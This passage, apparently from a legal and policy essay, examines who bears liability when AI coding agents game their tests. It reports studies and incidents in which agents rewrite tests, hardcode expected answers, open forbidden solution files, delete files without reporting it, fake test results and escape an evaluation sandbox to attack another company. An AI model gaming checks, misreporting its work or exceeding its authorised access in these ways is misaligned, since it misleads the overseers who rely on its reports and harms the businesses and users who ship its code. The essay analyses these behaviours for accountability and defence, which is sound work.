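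Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and has no conflicts of interest. That is some protection against a careless audit, but AIUC runs the technical tests and also decides which firms may audit. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor from those firms. It also decides which agent and tools the certificate covers, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". Zeltser advises buyers to treat a certificate as useful evidence, find out which version of the product it covers, and ask for the latest quarterly results.

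### Lovable's data exposure in 2026

Three months before Lovable earned its certificate, a security researcher showed that anyone with a free Lovable account could read other users' source code, database passwords and conversations with the AI. The researcher had reported the flaw through the company's bug-reporting programme on 3 March, and made it public on 20 April. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that Lovable had fixed the flaw only for new projects and had closed a second report as a duplicate. One exposed project, from the Danish non-profit Connected Women in AI, gave access to a database of real people's names, job titles and payment identifiers.

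Lovable first denied there had been a data breach. It later admitted it had accidentally reopened access to users' chats in February while reorganising its permissions, according to The Stack. It also said the contractor handling bug reports had closed them because it thought the chats were supposed to be public.

The fault was in Lovable's own platform, not in an app its agent had written for a customer, and nothing suggests that an agent gamed a check. The case also doesn't count against AIUC-1, which Lovable did not yet have. But Lovable did have an audited SOC 2 report at the time, so the case is a fair test of how much certification can achieve. AIUC-1 is usefully stricter in requiring companies to prevent an agent from exposing one customer's data to another, and a quarterly test might have found the flaw in February or March. After 3 March, however, Lovable already had a report of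 the flaw and needed to act on it rather than test for it.

In February 2026, Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found 16 security flaws in an agent-written education app on Lovable, which the company had featured on its own site. The worst was a reversed login rule that gave anonymous visitors full access and blocked people who had logged in. It exposed 18,697 users' records. Testing the app once as a logged-in user would have revealed the error.

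Lovable usually holds the person who built an app responsible for its security flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database of security flaws, describes a weakness that let outsiders read or change data in apps made with Lovable. Lovable disputed the entry because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting its own app's data. Insurance would be most valuable to Lovable's customers in this situation, provided that the insurer treated an insecure app as the agent's failure and not the customer's mistake.

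### When one flaw affects many firms

*The Next Web* describes a 2025 study in which 170 of 1,645 apps made with Lovable let anyone obtain personal information. If an insurer had covered all 1,645, it could have faced about 170 similar claims at once. This kind of risk is hard to insure because insurers rely on most customers not having losses in the same year.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $400,000. It expects ten losses a year, costing $4 million, so it must charge each firm about $4,000 plus something for expenses and profit. If the firms' losses are independent, the total will usually be close to $4 million, and a year with more than 20 losses would occur less than once in 500 years.

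If instead all 1,000 firms use the same agent, and the 1 per cent is the chance that a flaw in its model harms every one of them, the average cost is still $4 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $400 million in the other, a hundred years of premiums before expenses and profit. It must either hold that much money in reserve or pay a reinsurer to take some of the risk, and either choice makes the policy more expensive.

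Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. A common measure of how much the insurer's yearly cost varies is the standard deviation:

standard deviation = L × √[N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)]

Here N is the number of firms, p is each firm's chance of a loss, L is the size of the loss, and ρ is the correlation between any two firms' losses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). In the example, the standard deviation is about $1.3 million when ρ is 0 and about $40 million when ρ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.05 raises the standard deviation to about $9 million, more than twice the expected cost.

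Signing up more firms doesn't remove the risk from correlated losses. The variation in losses per firm shrinks towards zero as the insurer grows if losses are independent, but with a correlation of 0.05 it never falls below about $8,900.

Nobody knows the right value of ρ for coding agents. If a model tended to game tests, every firm using it would be exposed, but each firm's program is different, so the resulting bugs would cause different losses at different times. That makes a single catastrophic year less likely than it would be for a security flaw that criminals can exploit everywhere at once. But an insurer may have charged all these firms less because their software passed its tests. If the agent games tests, testing protects every firm less than the insurer assumed. The risk can also change mid-policy, when the vendor releases a new model.

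Insurers can limit the total they will pay for one event, as some do in cyber insurance. The limit keeps the insurer solvent but leaves firms with less cover when a flaw is widespread. Insurance tied to a certified agent increases the risk of many claims at once, because all the customers it covers use the same product. Covering firms that use different agents would spread the risk, but less than it might appear, since tools from different companies can run on the same underlying model.

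## Who is able to stop an agent from gaming its checks

Each of these views puts the cost of defective software on whoever its supporters think can best prevent the harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called that party the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). For an ordinary bug, it is usually the deployer, which knows what the software is for. It is harder to say who can best prevent an agent from gaming its checks. The tendency comes largely from the vendor's training, but the agent acts on it in a system the deployer set up, often on tests the deployer wrote. Researchers usually call this behaviour reward hacking, and they have measured how often agents do it and how well some precautions work.

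### Why training can teach gaming

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task many times, and a program scores each attempt, usually by running tests. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. An attempt that rewrites the test so that it passes gets the same score as one that fixes the bug.

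A simple equation, borrowed from evolutionary theory, shows which way the training pushes:

change in p ∝ p × (1 − p) × (g − h)

Let p be the share of attempts in which the model games the test, g the chance that gaming passes, and h the chance that honest work passes. On a hard task, honest work might pass 5 per cent of the time and gaming 90 per cent, so training raises p. A developer can lower g by writing tests that are harder to game, or raise h by leaving out tasks the model can't yet solve. It can also start from a model that rarely games tests, since training can't reinforce something the model never does.

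Tests that an agent can game are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 programming tasks from public benchmarks, the standard problem sets for comparing models. The researchers told three leading models to look for ways to pass without doing the work, without showing them the test code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22 per cent. Because they were following instructions, this result shows how often they could game the tests, not how often they would do so unprompted. But a developer that trained a model on tasks like these would sometimes reward gaming by accident.

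Agents can also game their checks without editing a test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogues behaviour in software repair tasks, describes an agent that looked up the published fix for a bug online and requested a copy. Other agents decided what to keep in their code by reasoning about hidden tests instead of the bug.

The habit of cheating can also spread beyond the training tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

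### Gray Swan's results from December 2026

The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched the most current public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking test puts 20 models through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. The table combines figures from the tracker with others that Faisal reports.

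| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four open models scored between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent.

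The scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. If that means about 125 runs per model, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated roughly once. Counts this small make the order of the models near the top uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the gap between the models at the top and those at the bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

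Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than gaming a check. Besides tampering with the scoring, it includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. A deployer would want to know about that behaviour too, but the headline rate doesn't measure how often the agent would rewrite a test.

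Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Why other tests give different rates

An older test, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), isolates gaming more cleanly. It takes tasks from two established coding benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass shows that it departed from them, and nobody has to judge its motives or read through its work.

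The researchers told the agents to put the instructions first and not to modify the tests. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, still passed 76 per cent of the impossible tasks in a set drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9 per cent in a set of short, self-contained puzzles. Some agents rewrote the test, while others wrote code that checked for the test's input and returned the expected answer, like the invoicing agent that returned $100 for three particular items.

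Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, used a different temptation. They took 89 programming tasks that agents can solve honestly and added a folder containing the solution and the tests, with a notice indicating that the agent should stay out. Software recorded every time an agent opened the planted files. With no further warning, the five agents they tested opened them in 23 to 48 per cent of runs, and tended to do so more often on harder tasks, as the equation above would predict.

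Opening a leaked answer is milder than falsifying a test, and agents sometimes admitted to it. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote in its final report that it had read the solution and offered to redo the task without it. The run counts as gaming, but a deployer that read the report wouldn't have been misled.

Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on two older tests. On *ImpossibleBench*, each model gamed between 78 and 100 per cent of the impossible tasks. On *EvilGenie*, where cheating is easy, none exceeded 2 per cent. The ranking also changed between tests. GLM-5.2, an open model, gamed most often when it could open a leaked solution and least often on *ImpossibleBench*. A vendor could therefore advertise a rate of 2 per cent or less, and a critic could cite 78 per cent or more for the same model, without either misquoting the research.

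### How far the results apply to ordinary work

These published rates come from scenarios that researchers built to provoke gaming, so they probably overstate how often agents do it in ordinary business work. Researchers build them this way because a test in which no agent cheats can't distinguish between models. The impossible tasks are the extreme case, since an agent can pass them only by cheating. Most business tasks have an honest solution, and most business systems don't contain a folder of answers.

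People who look for gaming may also miss some of it. Roth and colleagues detected only the two kinds they had planned for, so they describe their rates as a lower bound. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an AI system to look for cheating in its evaluations of models' hacking skills. It also treats its counts as lower bounds, because the system may overlook cases. When NIST searched past evaluations for cheating, people confirmed each successful case it reported, but the agency still warned against treating the figures as "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". A model may also behave better in a scenario it recognises as a test.

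Reports from ordinary users are the main alternative. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI system sorted them into overlapping categories, classing 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. The reports are unverified, but they show that gaming happens outside laboratories. They can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without complaint. They probably also undercount gaming in particular, because users notice a deleted database at once but may never notice a changed test.

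The scenarios are more useful for comparing models. If one model cheats fifty times as often as another under the same conditions, a business has good reason to expect some difference between them in its own work, even if it can't predict how large.

### What vendors can change

A comparison of two models from the same company suggests that vendors have considerable control over whether an agent games its checks. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 per cent, a change to the model that no customer could have made.

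OpenAI reports a larger improvement on its own test. In July 2026 a group of its agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to get a better score. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a hard or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds in normal use, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none.

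OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes throughout its training, including the text it first learned from and how its work was graded during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI has not published enough to show which change helped most, so outsiders can't yet say what a competing vendor should copy.

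A vendor that trains away one kind of rule-breaking may leave or worsen another. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 during simulated cybersecurity evaluations. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, and the scenarios were very different from work on invoicing software.

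A tool maker also has some control, even if it doesn't train the model. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, can't retrain Claude, but it can decide what instructions Cursor sends the model, whether the agent can edit test files by default, and how prominently the summary shows reviewers that a test was changed. When the tool maker and the model developer are different companies, holding "the vendor" responsible doesn't settle which of them could have prevented the problem.

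Vendors may also be able to detect gaming that deployers can't see. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it writes code. They trained it on 173,561 coding sessions from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with every attempted shortcut marked, including those that failed. Combined with simple features of the finished files, the monitor scored 0.997 on a scale where 1 means it always ranks gaming above honest work on the same problem and 0.5 is no better than chance. It added about eight thousandths of a second of delay.

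A deployer that runs an open model on its own computers could use such a monitor. A deployer that pays for Claude or GPT receives the model's output but not its internal computations, so only the model's developer could use one. It is not yet clear whether the method works as well on the much larger models that businesses mostly use.

### Clearer instructions

The easiest precaution for a deployer is to tell the agent not to cheat. Roth and colleagues measured the effect by giving each agent the same 89 tasks under five sets of instructions. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted solution or tests.

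| Agent's model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using a possible leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

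A general warning cut cheating roughly in half for four of the agents, and a specific warning almost eliminated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more often with a general warning than without one, and still opened the folder in 16.3 per cent of runs when the instructions expressly forbade it. Under the same ban, GLM-5.2 noted that it must not read the files in the folder but reasoned that it might be allowed to run them.

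The researchers consider the general warning the most realistic, because a deployer usually doesn't know in advance which shortcut an agent will find. That is true of many shortcuts but not of edits to tests, which the invoicing firm could easily have foreseen and specifically forbidden.

The wording of an agent's instructions also affects how often it games its tests. Zhong and colleagues tried four versions of their instructions on a set of short impossible tasks. All four prohibited changing the tests. The loosest also told the agent to pass all tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. GPT-5 gamed the tests 92 per cent of the time under the loosest version and 1 per cent under the strictest. Another OpenAI model, o3, still did so 33 per cent of the time under the strictest version. The effect was much smaller on tasks from real software projects,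 where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66 to 54 per cent.

Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person helped more on those harder tasks. GPT-5's rate of gaming the checks dropped from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option suits impossible tasks especially well, since stopping is the right response to them, but a business would need someone available to answer the flags.

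An agent may not follow an instruction, though. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) recounts an incident in which an agent on Replit, a service for building apps, reportedly deleted a live database and produced false test results. The user had told it to stop making changes, reportedly repeating commands eleven times in capital letters. Models have improved since then, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that a deployer can't assume a clear prohibition will work with every agent.

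### Tests the agent cannot see or change

Technical restrictions don't depend on the agent's cooperation. A deployer can make test files read-only or run the final tests on a separate system that the agent can't access. In the invoicing example, either measure would have stopped the agent from changing the expected total to $75.

Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests worked best with models that cheated mainly by editing the tests. In one set of tasks, Claude models did this in more than 79 per cent of their successful cheating. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, many of which read-only files don't prevent. Agents solved ordinary tasks about as well with read-only tests as without them.

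Hiding the tests altogether reduced successful cheating almost to zero. Part of that result comes from the experiment's design, because an agent can hardly guess a wrong answer it has never seen. Hiding tests can still expose cheating in ordinary work. If the invoicing firm keeps back a test with four items totalling $130, a program that returns $100 for three particular items will fail it.

Hidden tests also made agents worse at honest work, because the agents could no longer use the tests to learn what the program should do. A firm can reduce this problem by showing the agent some tests and withholding others. It must then decide how much to tell the agent about failures. When Zhong and colleagues let agents try again after each failed submission, the average success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80 to 83 per cent, but the cheating rate on impossible tasks rose from 33 to 38 per cent.

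Neither restriction helps if the deployer's tests are poor. Many firms also ask the agent to write the tests. An agent that misunderstands the task may then write a test that confirms the misunderstanding, without gaming anything. A person who knows what the invoices should look like still has to supply some of the correct results for the tests.

### Review by AI systems and by people

Another safeguard is to have a person or another AI examine the work. Zhong and colleagues gave AI reviewers the records of successful cheating. The reviewers caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on short tasks but only 42 to 65 per cent on tasks from real software projects, which are closer to what businesses do.

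Catching a cheat may not be enough when several agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of the agents cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, 94 per cent cheated too.

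Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent further cheating. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of the agents that could see it still went on to cheat. The effect also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new task where they could not see teammates' work, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen none.

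*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. In one experiment, four agents attempted the same task and another combined their work into a final version. When the only passing attempt came from an agent that cheated, the cheat often survived. When an honest attempt also passed, almost no cheats survived. A deployer that runs several agents could therefore keep rejected work out of their shared record and ask for more than one solution to important tasks. The model developer doesn't make these choices about how to organise the work.

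Much less is known about human reviewers. No published study seems to measure how often they approve agent-written code that has gamed its tests. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) comes closest, examining how people on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, treat security-related changes proposed by agents. It uses the outcome and speed of the review as signs of scrutiny, but a slow review can still miss a defect.

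People can recognise gaming when they look for it. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers read records of coding sessions and labelled any gaming they found. Their agreement was high, at 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But they knew what they were looking for and could read the whole session, whereas an employee with many pull requests to approve may see only the final code and the passed checks.

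Jha and colleagues cite a study in which developers who used AI assistants wrote less secure code than others but were more confident that it was secure. If reviewers are similarly overconfident, they may check least carefully when an agent's work looks most polished. A firm can partly compensate by having its system flag every altered test, so that reviewers at least know where to look.

### What a deployer can know before buying

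Choosing a different model may do more than any of these precautions. On Gray Swan's figures, a business that switched from Grok 4.7 to Claude Fable 5.2 would reduce cheating by more than 90 per cent in those scenarios. The tracker is an improvement because buyers before December 2026 had to rely mostly on what vendors published about their own models.

The test still leaves a buyer unsure how a model will behave in practice. Keeping the scenarios private protects the test, but it also prevents the buyer from checking whether the scenarios resemble its own work. The results apply to one version of a model, and the next may behave differently. The same model may also behave differently in Cursor than in the vendor's own tool, because the instructions and permissions differ.

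A large deployer can run a trial. It could give the agent a few hundred old tasks for which it already has good solutions, hold back some of the tests and record every change to the rest. The number of tasks matters, because gaming may be rare. If an agent completes n trials without gaming any, the highest rate r that remains plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, comes from

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

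If an agent completes 50 trials without gaming its checks, its true rate of gaming could still be about 6 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 such trials. The trials must also resemble the firm's future work, and the firm has to recognise gaming when it happens. A company with a dozen employees is unlikely to do this testing, and would have to repeat it whenever the vendor changed the model.

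The vendor already runs many such tests and can spread their cost across all its customers. It could publish how often each version of its agent games its checks, along with the instructions and permissions used in the tests. Buyers could then make a better choice, although they would still need outside tests to know whether the vendor had picked a scenario that favored its agent.

### How the precautions combine

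The vendor's and the deployer's precautions work at different stages, so their effects multiply. For a firm that makes N changes to its software,

gamed changes released = N × g × (1 − d)

where g is now the share of changes in which the agent games a check, and d is the share of those that the firm catches. Suppose the firm makes 1,000 changes a year with an agent that games 20 per cent of them. If it catches none, it releases 200. Reviews that catch 60 per cent would reduce this to 80. An agent that games only 4 per cent would reduce it to 40 without any review, and the two measures together would leave 16. In practice the cases that survive better training may also be harder to spot, so the combined benefit could be smaller.

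The deployer influences both numbers, since it chooses the agent, writes the instructions and controls access to the tests. That supports the view that it should pay when it leaves an agent free to rewrite the tests that decide whether its code ships. The deployer can lock those files without knowing how the model was trained. The case for making the deployer pay is weaker when the gaming survives locked tests and a competent review, because the deployer can then do little except switch agents, while the model developer can still change the training for every customer.

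How much a deployer can do also depends on its technical skill. A bank has engineers who can hide tests from an agent and question its work. Jha and colleagues point out that people with little programming knowledge now build whole applications by conversation and may struggle to find their flaws. A florist who asks an agent for an ordering system may not know that it has tests, let alone that the agent can edit them. For that customer, the tool maker's default settings and the developer's training are almost the only protection.

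## Whether gaming can be proved after the harm

Liability for carelessness or for a defective agent helps claimants only if they can prove what happened. A breach of warranty is the easiest to prove, since the wholesaler needs to show only that the program left items off its bills. Proof of gaming matters more when a claimant alleges gross negligence to escape a liability cap, sues without a contract, or wants to hold the vendor liable as well as the deployer. By the time the claimant sues, months may have passed, and the defendants hold most of the evidence.

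### What the claimant has to show

The table lists what a claimant might need to prove. Few claims require all of it.

| Fact to prove | Most useful record | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made the change, not an employee | Log of the agent's session | Deployer, and sometimes the vendor |
| The change made a check pass without fixing the fault | Version history, with the old and new tests | Deployer |
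| An honest check would have stopped the release | The original test and the firm's release rules | Deployer |
| The deployer should have noticed | Review comments, alerts and earlier incidents | Deployer |
| The vendor knew its agent tended to do this | Model version, internal tests and customer complaints | Vendor, though the deployer's log may name the version |

Version history is the record of every saved change to a program's files. In the invoicing example, it would show the expected total changing from $100 to $75 while the faulty sum stayed the same. An expert could restore the $100 test and run it on the released program. If the program failed, that would be good evidence that the original test would have stopped the release, and nobody would have to explain how the AI model works. If the agent had instead written code that returns $100 for three particular items, that code would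 still be in the program.

The history is a less reliable record of who made the change and why. As the Moonwell case showed, a line naming an AI as co-author doesn't establish who wrote which part. Many teams also merge an agent's successive changes into one, which can erase the intermediate steps.

A session log can fill these gaps because it can include the requests, commands and test results that Jha and colleagues describe. It might show that an employee told the agent to change the expected total, which would give the vendor a good defence, or that the agent reported the altered test and nobody read the report. Either finding would hurt the deployer, which usually holds the log.

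### How long the records last

Version history normally lasts as long as the project, but session logs can disappear within weeks. In 2025, by default, Claude Code deleted its session files from the user's computer after 30 days, and GitHub kept automated test logs for 90 days. Vendors typically kept their copies of business customers' sessions for 30 days or less, except in cases of suspected misuse.

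The wholesaler might not discover an invoicing error until an annual audit. By then, it could have the altered test but no record of what anyone told the agent. Some vendors also show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the fullest account of why the agent changed the test may exist only briefly and only on the vendor's servers.

### Why running the agent again may not settle it

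An expert could give the same agent the same task to see whether it games the test again, but the rerun may not match the original. Models usually generate text partly at random, so two identical runs can take different paths. Even with that randomness turned off, the output can vary slightly depending on how the vendor's servers group different customers' requests. The vendor may also have updated or retired the model, and the tool maker may have changed the instructions it sends to the model.

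Suppose the agent games this particular task 4 per cent of the time. The chance that 20 reruns are all honest is

(1 − 0.04)²⁰ ≈ 0.44

A vendor that produced 20 reruns in which the agent didn't game the test would have shown very little. A rerun in which the agent did game the test would show that it could, but not that it did so on the day in question. Hundreds of reruns would be more useful in a design defect claim, which depends on the agent's general tendency, if the vendor still had the same version and let the expert use it.

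### Disclosure under Article 9

The rules on proof in Articles 9 and 10 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) help only people, so the wholesaler, as a company, can't use them.

Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. In the example of the Munich photo app, a customer could show that the pictures opened before the update and not afterwards. The firm would then probably have to hand over the altered test. The court could also require the firm to present the evidence in a form that an outsider can understand. Recital 42 extends disclosure to documents that the firm must create by compiling or sorting the evidence it has.

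A vendor might object that its training methods and internal test results are trade secrets. The court must consider this and can restrict who sees the documents or allow redacted copies, but under the directive, secrecy doesn't automatically justify refusing disclosure. Defendants can also request evidence, such as the customer's backups.

Article 9 applies only to the parties to the case, because recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A customer who sues only the photo firm may therefore be unable to obtain the vendor's test results. The customer could solve this by also suing the vendor, if the altered test made the claim against the vendor plausible. It would be harder to obtain a log that the firm deleted on its normal schedule before anyone complained, because the log is arguably no longer "at the defendant's disposal".

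Procedure will also differ by country. Reed Smith reports that some countries are writing new disclosure rules while others rely wholly or partly on existing ones. Belgium's government accepts that the directive goes further than the country's current rule on producing documents. In many member states, a company's correspondence with its in-house lawyers is not privileged, so a claimant might obtain an internal legal memo about gaming.

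### Presumptions under Article 10

The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Article 10 of the European Union's directive requires the court to presume a defect, a causal link or both in five situations, though the defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

| Trigger | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect | A vendor withholds its test results on gaming |
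| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | Defect | A product lacks logging that the law requires |
| The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect | An update makes photographs unreadable |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | A robot that stops too late hits a pedestrian |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Proof would require explaining how a model works internally |

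The rule on obvious malfunctions helps the customer against the photo firm, whose app visibly failed. It is less useful against the vendor, because the agent's own failure, a change to a test, was easy to miss. A claimant suing the vendor would more likely rely on the rule on excessive difficulty. Under Recital 48, the claimant must argue that the difficulties are excessive but does not have to prove this or explain the AI system's particular characteristics.

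This presumption applies only if the difficulties remain after disclosure. If the version history plainly shows the altered test, the claimant will have to use that evidence in the ordinary way. The claimant would have more difficulty showing that the agent's behaviour came from a defect in the agent and not from the deployer's instructions.

Claimants may also be able to build on one another's cases. Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The principle comes from a case about pacemakers. A claimant could argue that every customer using one version of a model has the same product. A vendor would not necessarily escape liability because a reviewer was careless. Under Article 13, a defendant cannot reduce its liability on the ground that a third party also contributed to the damage, although the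 vendor could still deny that the agent's defect was a cause.

According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain there. The directive doesn't expressly allow countries to vary this threshold, so the courts may have to decide whether the proposals comply.

### American discovery and inference from circumstances

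American law has no equivalent presumptions, but its discovery rules are broad. In federal court, a party can demand any unprivileged evidence that is relevant and proportionate to the case, question employees under oath and subpoena companies outside the lawsuit. The wholesaler could therefore seek the vendor's records while suing only the invoicing firm. But a judge is unlikely to order an expensive search of a vendor's training records for a claim capped at $30,000. Arbitration, which Anthropic's business customers must use, usually allows less discovery than a court.

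A company must preserve evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its documents about the Hugging Face attack, and a customer who suspects gaming could send a similar letter. If a company carelessly loses electronic records it had a duty to preserve, a federal judge can order steps to repair the damage to the other side's case. But the judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. The European presumption for failing to disclose evidence doesn't require such intent.

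American courts can also infer carelessness from the circumstances. Anat Lior, the Drexel law professor, told Axios that courts "need not always pierce the black box to assign liability". She argued that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the underlying data. The majority in *Escola* used this kind of inference when it upheld the award to the waitress injured by an exploding bottle.

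Lior's argument is convincing for physical accidents, like a robot hitting a pedestrian in plain view. It is weaker for the invoicing program because careful firms release bugs too, so a wrong total is weak evidence of carelessness. The altered test is stronger evidence. A judge who sees that the agent changed the test's expected total but left the faulty calculation in place can conclude, without knowing how the model works internally, that the agent gamed the test.

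That doesn't establish which company was at fault. Courts traditionally draw the inference against whoever controlled the thing that caused the harm, but here the deployer controlled the release and the vendor controlled the training. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the California Supreme Court let a patient injured under anaesthetic use the inference against everyone who had been in charge of his care. Courts have been cautious about extending that approach.

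### Whether published cheating rates show knowledge

A vendor that has published how often its agent cheats can hardly argue that the cheating was unforeseeable. Negligence generally requires that a company could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. The vendor could still argue that researchers designed the test to provoke cheating and that ordinary customers rarely encounter such behavior. That argument concerns how likely the harm was, and therefore how much precaution was reasonable, rather than whether the harm was foreseeable.

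The same figures can count against a deployer that read them or should have read them. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. He advises companies to document how they control the risk, which gives careful deployers a reason to keep their logs.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain* that the AI companies that warn most honestly "create the most discoverable evidence of foreseeability", and they expect those companies' lawyers to push for less candour. They also give the opposing view that frequent warnings and efforts to protect users could help a company's defence.

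Publishing less would give a vendor limited protection. Claimants could still obtain its internal results through discovery, and it would have known about the problem without warning anyone. Outside testers like Gray Swan also publish their own figures. Not testing for gaming at all is more tempting, because punitive damages usually require proof that a company knew of a danger or consciously disregarded it. But after so much public research on gaming, a vendor that refused to test for it would risk being accused of wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of knowledge, which the law often treats much like knowledge itself.

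Strict liability weakens a vendor's incentive to remain ignorant, since the claimant need not show what the vendor knew. Some incentive remains, because a high cheating rate can help prove that the agent was defective. Legislators could require every vendor to publish comparable results, so that candid companies are not at a disadvantage. They could instead restrict the use of these results in court, as American law does with the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, but that would deprive claimants of useful evidence.

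### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

A lawsuit filed in September 2026 shows how a claimant can use a company's own reports to allege prior knowledge. The suit concerns the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, not defective software that a business had shipped.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST alleges about 700 agents joined the attack. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access and does not seek damages.

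LASST relies on a California computer crime law that applies to anyone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, so it has to allege knowledge. LASST claims both that the agents knowingly broke in and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the complaint's timeline, which draws largely on reports that OpenAI and METR, a research non-profit, published in August:

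- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, an internal software tool.
- On 26 June, they took administrator control of the tool.
- On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised tool offline.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests.
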